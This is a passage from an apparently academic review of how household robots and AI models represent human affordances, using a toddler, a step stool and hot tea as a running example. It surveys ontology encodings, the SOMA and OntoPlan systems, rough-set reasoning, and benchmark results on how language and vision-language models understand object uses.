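The evidence for the theory is thin. Liao and Holz gave thought experiments to eight people aged 25 to 30. In one, all eight said they could cross a sturdy plank with a safety net underneath. When the net was gone and the drop was several hundred feet, five said they couldn't. Liao and Holz conclude that predicted utility had changed while confidence in the physical action stayed much the same. But some people may have thought fear would make them lose their balance, in which case their confidence had changed too.

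Liao and Holz also use predicted utility to explain social rules. You could tap a stranger on the forehead, but you don't because you expect it to go badly. This may explain why most people follow such rules, but it implies that a rule matters only because breaking it harms the person who breaks it. A robot that expected no penalty for emptying the urn would have no reason not to empty it.

Like an invitation, predicted utility helps a robot predict what someone will do but can leave out the harm. The toddler's predicted utility for climbing the stool includes getting the biscuit but not being burned by the tea, because tea has never burned her.

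## Writing affordances into a robot's knowledge base

Premise 5 also requires that the affordances a robot needs fit in a finite model. A neural network is finite, but people can't easily read what it has learned. Some roboticists instead write affordances into a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules that a program can search and reason with. To do this, they must decide what kind of statement an affordance is.

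### Classes, relations and rules

A knowledge base gets its vocabulary from a formal ontology. The ontology supplies classes such as "mug" and "person", relations such as "carries", and constraints on what each relation can connect (*Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair*, 2026). A program called a reasoner then derives facts that nobody entered. For example, if a robot is in the kitchen and is carrying a mug, the reasoner infers that the mug is in the kitchen. In *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the reasoner expanded 2,908 facts about one building to 19,394.

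Ontologies usually arrange objects in a tree of classes, where a mug is a kind of container and a hammer is a kind of tool. Uses fit badly into such a tree, because a hammer, like Gibson's stone, can also be a paperweight or a doorstop. *Foundations of the Socio-physical Model of Activities (SOMA) for Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Beßler, Porzel and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates classes from roles. In SOMA, an ontology for robots that do everyday tasks, a hammer is always a tool but plays the role of a doorstop in some situations, much as a person plays the role of a student for a few years.

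### One mug, three encodings

Suppose a designer wants to record who can reach a mug of hot tea on the counter. According to *Agent-Exploitation Affordances*, some ontologies attach the affordance to the mug, while others link a particular agent to the mug, as in "Bob can grab mug". These options roughly match Turvey's view of affordances as dispositions and Chemero's view of them as relations. *Towards a logic of affordances* adds the surroundings as a third term, which here would include whether a step stool is by the wall or by the counter.

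| What the designer records | Robot | Adult | Toddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of the mug | Reachable(mug) | The same entry | The same entry |
| A relation between agent and mug | CanReach(robot, mug) | CanReach(adult, mug) | No entry |
| A relation between agent, mug and surroundings | CanReach(robot, mug, stool anywhere) | CanReach(adult, mug, stool anywhere) | CanReach(toddler, mug, stool by counter) |

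The encodings differ in which questions they let the robot answer:

| Question | Property | Agent and mug | Agent, mug and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reach the mug? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the toddler reach it? | Can't tell her from the adult | No, which is wrong if the stool is by the counter | Only if the stool is by the counter |
| Would moving the stool keep her away from it? | No answer | No answer | Yes |
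| Would the tea burn her? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The robot can determine what to do about the hazard only from the three-place relation. It can't answer the last question from any of the encodings unless someone adds a separate entry for scalding.

The three-place relation needs far more entries if the designer lists every case. With ten movable objects that can each be in five places, the kitchen has $5^{10}$ arrangements, or almost 10 million. A rule can replace most of the list. For example, a person can reach an object if it is no higher than her reach plus the height of something beside it that she can climb. A toddler who can reach 85 cm from the floor can reach 110 cm from a 25 cm stool, so she can get a mug at 90 cm if the stool is beside it.

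*Representation, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems* (Langley, Sridharan and Meadows, 2018) proposed affordances with numerical conditions of this kind, such as whether a tool weighs less than the agent can lift. It also proposed splitting complex affordances into simpler ones. Hammering a nail requires gripping the handle, lifting the hammer and hitting the nail with its head, and a slippery handle or a very narrow head is enough to make the attempt fail. A robot that split up "reaching the tea" in this way could look for the easiest step to prevent. The paper also suggested that a robot could use affordances to guess people's intentions. If someone holding a nail reaches towards a hatchet and a screwdriver, she probably wants the hatchet, because its flat side can drive the nail in. Langley and his colleagues didn't build or test such a system.

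### How SOMA matches objects

In *A Formal Model of Affordances for Flexible Robotic Task Execution*, Beßler, Porzel and colleagues describe how SOMA treats affordances. They want a robot that needs to cover a pot to look for anything that could cover it, not only a lid.

In their model, a disposition is a quality of a single object. An affordance describes that disposition and specifies a task and two roles. The *bearer* is the object with the disposition, and the *trigger* is the object it works with. For example, a dishwasher is the bearer of a disposition to clean, and dirty cutlery is the trigger. The cutlery has a matching disposition to be cleaned, for which the roles are reversed.

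To check whether two objects match, a program tries adding three statements to the knowledge base:

1. Both dispositions are for the same task.
2. The first object can be the trigger for the second object's disposition.
3. The second object can be the trigger for the first object's disposition.

If these statements don't contradict anything already in the knowledge base, the objects match. Using queries based on the same model, a reasoner inferred that a refrigerator can bring pancake mix to a set temperature but can't do the same to a stove.

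This test accepts anything the designers haven't ruled out. If they had forgotten to specify that a stove is neither a substance nor food, the program couldn't have ruled out putting the stove in the refrigerator. Beßler and colleagues therefore use the ontology only to find candidates, which they then test in a physics simulation. They tested whether a cup, a plate and a spatula could each cover a pot. The program places each object on the pot, sends a pellet towards the inside and checks whether the pellet gets in.

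A match doesn't mean that anyone can use the two objects together, because the model leaves out agents' abilities. It could represent that a stool supports things, but not that a particular toddler can climb it. *Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities* (2023) describes how to infer what an agent can do from its components. This suits robots, because their manufacturers know their parts. Someone would have to estimate a toddler's abilities or watch her.

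### Agents who use other agents

An agent can sometimes get a result by asking someone else. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* represents this by treating a person and an object as a pair that another agent can use. In one example, a human can cut a tomato and a robot can't:

1. The knowledge base records that the human can cut the tomato.
2. It adds a new item, the pair (human, tomato).
3. If the robot can communicate with the human, the knowledge base records that the robot can cut the tomato by means of this pair.

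Pairs can also contain other pairs. If one agent can pick up a dirty knife and another can run the dishwasher, a third agent can get the knife washed by talking to both of them.

What a toddler can do therefore depends partly on the home robot. She may not be able to open the biscuit cupboard, but she can ask the robot to open it. A model of only what she can do with her own hands would leave out such requests.

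The patterns don't yet cover two agents lifting a heavy table together when neither can lift it alone. The researchers also still have to test the patterns on a robot.

### Borderline cases

A knowledge base describes people by a limited set of properties, so it may not distinguish two people with different abilities. In an example from *Towards a logic of affordances*, two basketball players are both 181 cm tall with professional-level agility, but only one can dunk a ball. The other might have a knee injury that the knowledge base doesn't record.

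The paper deals with such cases using rough sets, a mathematical tool for categories with uncertain borders. Let $[a]$ be everyone with the same recorded properties as person $a$, and define $[o]$ for objects and $[e]$ for environments in the same way. An affordance $\varphi$ then has a lower and an upper approximation:

$$(a,o,e) \in \underline{\varphi} \iff [a]\times[o]\times[e] \subseteq \varphi$$

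$$(a,o,e) \in \overline{\varphi} \iff \big([a]\times[o]\times[e]\big) \cap \varphi \neq \emptyset$$

The lower approximation contains a combination only if the action is possible in every combination that looks the same in the records, while the upper approximation contains it if the action is possible in at least one of them. Suppose two visiting children have the same recorded age and leg length as the toddler. One can climb the stool, but the other can't because an ear infection affects her balance. The records therefore leave it possible but not certain that the toddler can climb it.

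A robot could use the upper approximation to look for hazards and the lower one to decide whom to rely on. But rough sets don't measure how likely something is. The entry is "possible" whether one child in a hundred can open the bleach cupboard or 99 can.

The lower approximation can also lead to absurd conclusions. One example uses a group made up of all the cats with the same recorded properties as a cat called Koka, but not Koka herself. Nothing in the records distinguishes these cats from Koka, who is outside the group, so no cat is *certainly* in the group and its lower approximation is empty. The claim that every cat in the group chases every fish in every environment then counts as true, because the lower approximation contains no counterexamples. The authors suggest that this may be a reason to focus on upper approximations, but they have yet to develop a full logic for reasoning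 with them.

### Entries that people can read and change

People can read an affordance written in a robot's knowledge base and act on it. In *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026) simulated a robot librarian that explains why it is stuck. The program tests one hypothetical change at a time, such as opening a cabinet or moving a chair, and recalculates the robot's route. If opening the cabinet helps most, the robot asks someone to open it.

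The researchers generated 1,000 scenes, of which 189 contained an obstacle whose removal would help. In those scenes, an average of 78% of the program's top two suggestions were relevant, compared with 61% for a method that ranked objects by how close they were to the route. With eight extra irrelevant objects in each scene, the figures were 88% and 57%. This shows that knowing what people can move or open helps, but the researchers didn't compare the ontology with a neural network that had learned the same thing. The scenes were also simple grids in which every cabinet could be opened.

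An explicit model also lets people impose rules on a robot. In OntoPlan, a language model translates instructions into goals and conditions, and a separate planning program finds a sequence of actions. If someone asks the robot to open every closed door except the one to the home office, the system flags any action that would open the office door, and the planner may use only plans without flagged actions. A woman could use the same method to keep her mother's ashes in the urn, and she would have to state the rule but not explain it. People's preferences need their own entries in the model, so *An Ontological Model of User Preferences* (2023) extends SOMA to include them.

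OntoPlan succeeded at 89% of 150 household tasks, compared with 27% for the best rival system. All the systems used GPT-4o, which is much older than the strongest models at the end of 2026, so the gap may be smaller now. The test also gave OntoPlan a complete description of each building and checked its plans in software, without a robot.

Researchers have hardly tested these ways of encoding affordances on real robots. Beßler and colleagues tested their affordance model only in simulation, though they cite other work in which a robot learned from experience to fetch and place objects.

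### Missing, wrong and outdated entries

*An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) used explicit entries for different agents to compare four robots. The researchers' program listed the affordances needed to make breakfast and found that only TIAGo could use all of them. HSR failed because the researchers knew of no report that it could pour.

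Treating an unreported ability as absent is sensible when choosing a robot to pour milk, but would be dangerous when judging what a toddler can do. If nobody has recorded that she can open the oven, the robot shouldn't conclude that she can't. OWL, the standard language for writing ontologies, treats missing facts as unknown, but a program that uses the ontology can still count them as false, as this one did.

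Entries can also be wrong. Martorana and colleagues describe a robot called Stretch as able to hold objects, with no evidence that it can open things, but in their results it can open things and can't hold them. The robot descriptions in the knowledge base contain only 50 facts, so a knowledge base with thousands of facts about a household would probably have many more errors.

Someone or something also has to assign each object to a class. Shuai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From USD Scenes to Knowledge Graphs*, asked language models to do this for 125 objects in a simulated kitchen, using classes from a household version of SOMA. The models were right 90–96% of the time when the objects had descriptive names and 49–89% of the time when the names were abbreviated. They were right only 4–17% of the time when given geometry alone. Language models can save people much of the work if the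 objects already have names.

SOMA has more than 3,000 entered facts, and Beßler and colleagues call an ontology of this size difficult to maintain. At least one team member reviews every change, and a reasoner then checks the whole ontology for contradictions. But this check can't detect that a fact has stopped being true. An entry such as "the toddler can't climb the stool" would still pass after she learned to climb it.

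## What vision and language models know about human affordances

A robot's own trials show it what it can do, but premise 4 requires it to detect what people can do. Language models and vision-language models learn from text and pictures that people made, including childproofing guides, accident reports and photographs of people using things. A robot could use these models to learn about falls and burns, which it should never let happen in front of it.

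A model could "know" that a toddler can climb a step stool in three senses. It might answer correctly when asked. It might internally represent the stool as similar to an upturned bucket and other things she can climb. Or it might control a robot that moves the stool away from the counter when she is around. A test of one of these may reveal little about the others.

### Drying your feet with a shirt

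Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, argued that text alone can't teach a program what words mean, including what people can do with the things the words refer to. They imagine a traveller at a foreign airport who tries to read a sign using a dictionary written entirely in the local language, where every definition leads to more words she can't read. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, similarly notes that his students can all pick out red things but can't define "red", because people learn the word by seeing red things.

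Glenberg and Robertson tested whether a program could distinguish sensible new uses of an object from absurd ones. They wrote 18 short stories with three endings each. In one story, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. Students rated each ending from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The program, Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), represents a word as a few hundred numbers based on the texts it occurs in. Words that occur in similar texts have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated words have a similarity close to 0.

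| Type of ending | What Marissa puts in the sweater | Average LSA similarity of key words, all stories | Average student rating, all stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | Leaves | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable | Water | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Usual | Clothes | 0.25 | 6.10 |

The students easily separated the workable endings from the unworkable ones. LSA didn't, because Glenberg and Robertson had written the stories so that LSA would score both kinds similarly. The experiment therefore shows that people use information LSA lacks, but it doesn't rule out that another program could get that information from text.

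Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the test with the neural language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. In one story, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. The researchers measured the surprisal of each object, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. If a model gives "shirt" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "glasses" 1 in 8,000, their surprisals are about 10 and 13 bits.

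Only GPT-3, by far the largest of the three, gave unworkable objects reliably higher surprisal than workable ones (p = 0.003). This is evidence that text can teach at least something about affordances. But GPT-3's surprisal matched people's judgments poorly. It explained 13% of the variation in ratings from 123 students, while whether the action would work explained 34%.

Jones and colleagues suggest that larger models might close this gap, or that people might rely on bodily experience that text can't replace. They also describe earlier work that reproduced the human pattern by adding people's ratings of perceptual features to word statistics. LSA may therefore have fallen short because it lacked perceptual information, which a model could get without a body. Surprisal is also an indirect measure of what a model has learned. It reflects how likely someone is to write a sentence, and people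 rarely write about drying their feet with a shirt, even though it works.

Text is a better source for some affordances than for others. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019), Forbes, Holtzman and Choi used more than 200,000 human annotations to test the language models of the time, and concluded that the models learned only associations that people explicitly write down. A model can learn from text that toddlers pull hot drinks off counters, because safety guides warn parents about it, but not how far a particular toddler can reach, because nobody has written that down.

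All these models are now very old, but the newer ones in CreativityBench also often missed unusual uses.

### Two thousand questions about pictures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, tested 17 multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, on their 2,000-question benchmark, A4Bench. In the benchmark, 1,282 questions are about what an object affords because of lasting properties such as its shape, size or material. The other 718 are about affordances that are misleading or that depend on time, culture or the individual. A typical question shows a compass and asks which of five statements describe what it affords. Most questions don't name the object, and none indicates how many statements are correct. An answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement and no others.

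| What the question is about | Example | People (worst to best) | Best model for this type | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting properties | A compass | 82–86% | 15% | 2% |
| Misleading appearance | A pillow that looks like a fire hydrant | 84–87% | 70% | 45% |
| Time | Concrete that people can walk on once it has cured | 81–84% | 13% | 1% |
| Culture | A thumbs-up, which can mean approval or hail a taxi | 79–85% | 25% | 1% |
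| Individual | A stroller that seats infants but not adults | 76–82% | 12% | Under 1% |
| All questions | | 81–85% | 18% | 6% |

The models did worst on the questions about individuals, which are the closest to premise 4. However, the way Wang and colleagues built the benchmark exaggerates the gap between people and models. Question writers and models took turns revising the questions until a model got them wrong. The low scores therefore show that people can write affordance questions these models fail, but they don't measure how often the models would fail on questions that come up in a kitchen.

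The most common error was leaving out correct statements. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, was right about 68% of the statements it chose but found only 39% of the correct ones, while random guessing found 58%. For a question with three correct statements, 39% is an average of little more than one. Some models may have treated the questions as having a single answer, in which case the omissions would reflect a misunderstanding of the test rather than of affordances.

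### Right answers without the picture

Tests from 2026 show more clearly where the models fail. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) tested eight models on what motion a robot should apply to each of 19 objects with moving parts. The models got between 3 and 9 right, and none beat a program that ignored the picture and always gave the same answer. When the question named the part to act on, they got between 13 and 18 right. Eight of the objects needed a push, and naming the part raised the number of these that each model got right from at most one to seven or eight.

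The models had learned which actions go with which parts, but had trouble identifying the relevant part. Some of the improvement may have come from a less ambiguous question, since a microwave, for example, has both a door to pull and buttons to push.

*GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) followed this up with three OpenAI models. When the question marked the target region but didn't say what it was, the models scored 26%, 26% and 53%. Always giving the most common answer would also have scored 53%. The models could repeat the region's location almost exactly, so they hadn't failed to notice which region was marked.

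Sattigeri then removed the pictures. GPT-5 did no worse, and it did better on two of three scores. This suggests that many of its correct answers came from associations between words, such as "button" and "push". GPT-4o mini did lose accuracy in one condition, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

These results almost reverse Glenberg and Robertson's position, because the models had learned the link between parts and actions but had trouble connecting it to what was in front of them. A model needs that connection in a kitchen. Even if it can state that two-year-olds climb step stools, it still has to recognize that the object by the counter is a step stool and that the person next to it is two.

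A good test for a household robot would therefore use pairs of pictures that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether the stool is by the counter or across the room. A model that relied on words alone would give the same answer to both. A related test in GroundBench changes the request from the usual action to an unusual one. GPT-5 followed the unusual request in 86% of pairs, so it wasn't just repeating the most common use. But it failed every time the action changed from pushing to lifting straight up.

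### How models group objects

A model's correct answers don't show how it organises objects internally. The experiments with photographs of places showed that networks trained to name things may not group them by what people can do with them. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) found something similar for household-scale properties such as "graspable" and "stackable". Three models that match pictures with text (CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP) identified eight such properties with 46–52% accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 81%, and A4D, a model trained specifically on affordances, reached 98%.

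This shows that pictures contain enough information for a network to learn these distinctions. It is weaker evidence about what the other models represent, because comparing pictures with words without any training can miss information that a network contains. The test also seems to have used only about 39 pictures for each property, since the published scores are all multiples of 1/39.

GPT-5.4 did best on "rollable" (95%) and "openable" (92%), and worst on "liftable" (72%) and "movable" (62%), which depend heavily on who is trying. A model could score 98% on such labels and still not distinguish an adult who can lift a full laundry basket from a toddler who can't.

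In *Grounding human-object interaction to affordance behavior in multimodal datasets*, Henlein, Gopinath and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to separate conventional uses of objects from everything else people do with them. They labelled 600 combinations of object and verb, then applied the labels to about 33,600 training pictures of people with objects. Riding a bicycle and drinking from a bottle are conventional ("telic") uses, while holding either one is "Gibsonian", meaning that the object's structure merely makes it possible.

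The detector scored 27.6 out of 100 on mean average precision, which rewards a detector for ranking its correct detections above its false ones. The score is low partly because a detection counts only if the program also draws accurate boxes around the person and the object. To see whether it had learned more than a list of verbs, Henlein and colleagues retrained it without certain objects and actions:

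| Left out of training | Score with normal training | Score when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 46.7 | 35.7 |
| Cars | 33.5 | 20.4 |
| Wielding | 37.2 | 33.0 |
| Driving | 26.1 | 21.4 |
| Books and reading | 31.5 | 24.1 |
| Cars and driving | 22.6 | 15.6 |

The two columns are based on somewhat different test pictures, so the differences are approximate. Still, the detector kept much of its accuracy on objects that its training data never showed anyone using.

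Its internal representations also grouped objects in ways that nobody had labelled. Bottles overlapped with cups. Horses were near bicycles when people were riding the horses, but near dogs when people were interacting with the horses in other ways. Pictures of people in cars split into two clusters, and the one where hands on the steering wheel were easy to see was close to apples, knives and other things people hold. This is the best evidence here that training on uses can lead a network to represent objects by use, although the researchers didn't test whether the detector relied on these clusters.

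The labels limit what it could learn about people, however, because each depends only on the object and the verb. Sitting on a roped-off museum chair would get the same label as sitting on any other chair. Like VLAff's videos, the pictures show only what people did.

An object's orientation can matter as much as its type. For example, a toddler can climb a bucket when it is upside down. Henlein and colleagues tested PoseContrast, a program that estimates orientation, and found that it predicted the default upright position for almost everything. It correctly predicted the orientation of 8% of knives, whereas always guessing the most common orientation would have been correct for 18%.

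### Whose categories are they?

Suppose an engineer looks inside a model and finds a pattern of activity that appears whenever a picture contains something a toddler could climb. Is "climbable by toddlers" then one of the model's categories, or only the engineer's description? Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, give reasons to be suspicious. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

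1. What counts as an object depends on what people do with it. A piece of metal on a handle shows up as a hammer to people who have hammered or watched others do it.
2. A language model learns to produce what such people would say, without acting alongside them or living with the consequences.
3. To explain its answers, researchers group its internal activity under human labels.
4. The researchers may have supplied those categories themselves and then mistaken them for the model's.

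Pafla and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's study of how its model Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers grouped features of the model's activity by hand into clusters such as "Texas" and "capital". Pafla and colleagues note that the method gave interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts.

The first step is less convincing for a step stool, which a toddler can climb whatever her community's practices are. The fourth step describes a real risk, but researchers can test for it. Anthropic's researchers also altered the features and checked what happened to the output. If suppressing "Texas" changes the answer as we'd expect from the label, the label describes something in the model, even though a person chose the word. The clusters that Henlein and colleagues found haven't passed such a test, so "things people hold"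 may be partly the researchers' reading of a plot.

Pafla and colleagues also distrust benchmarks, because larger models can learn to pass any test that people can write down. A high score on A4Bench therefore wouldn't change their minds. GPT-5's success without pictures supports their suspicion, because the model answered correctly without seeing the situations the questions were about. But Sattigeri discovered this by removing the pictures from a benchmark, so a well-designed test can distinguish some kinds of mimicry from the ability being imitated.

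Their practical proposal is more useful to a robot's designers. They compare a simple score with a chatbot for deciding whether a patient with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The score adds 1 for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points are seen that day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result takes her to 2.5, so anyone in the clinic can see what changed the decision. The chatbot gives fluent reasons but no dependable answer about what would happen if only the troponin result were different.

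A parent has the same need when a robot reports that the tea is out of reach. If the robot uses an explicit rule, such as adding the stool's height to the toddler's reach, the parent can check what would happen if someone moved the stool. Pafla and colleagues accept that a large model could meet their standard if it came with explicit information that people can edit. A designer could use a vision-language model to propose the measurements and a separate rule to work out who can reach what.

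### From answers to actions

Models that answer questions about objects well can be much worse at indicating where to touch them. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, only three of the eight models located grasp points in real photographs better than a fixed guess that ignored the picture, and none did with computer-generated objects. *Embodied3DBench* (2026) found that grasp points and paths of movement were harder for models than the static layout of a scene. GPT-5 scored 89 for spatial relations between objects but 51 to 68 on the four affordance measures, which covered position and orientation. GPT-5 is older than the strongest models at the end of 2026, so these scores may be out of date.

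Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, explain why separate test scores can be misleading. Benchmarks can detect whether a system separates objects from their background or recognises what people can do with them, but not whether it combines these abilities. Researchers make the test easier when they supply information the system would normally have to work out, for example by naming a button before asking what to do with it. A robot in a kitchen has to find a stool, judge a child's size, predict whether the child will climb the stool and choose what to do, and an error at any stage can lead to the wrong action.

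Khetarpal and colleagues showed, in an experiment with coloured blocks, that language models can supply predictions to a planner. But neither that experiment nor the grasping tests measured whether a model takes account of what *another* person can do, which premise 4 depends on.

Researchers could use a simulated kitchen to test whether a robot acts on what it knows about people's abilities. They would ask it to fetch something from the top shelf using the step stool, without mentioning safety, and record where it left the stool. They would run the task with a toddler who can climb in the room, with a toddler too small to climb, and with only adults. If the robot left the stool by the counter equally often in all three cases, its model of what each toddler can do would not be affecting its actions, however well it answered questions about them.
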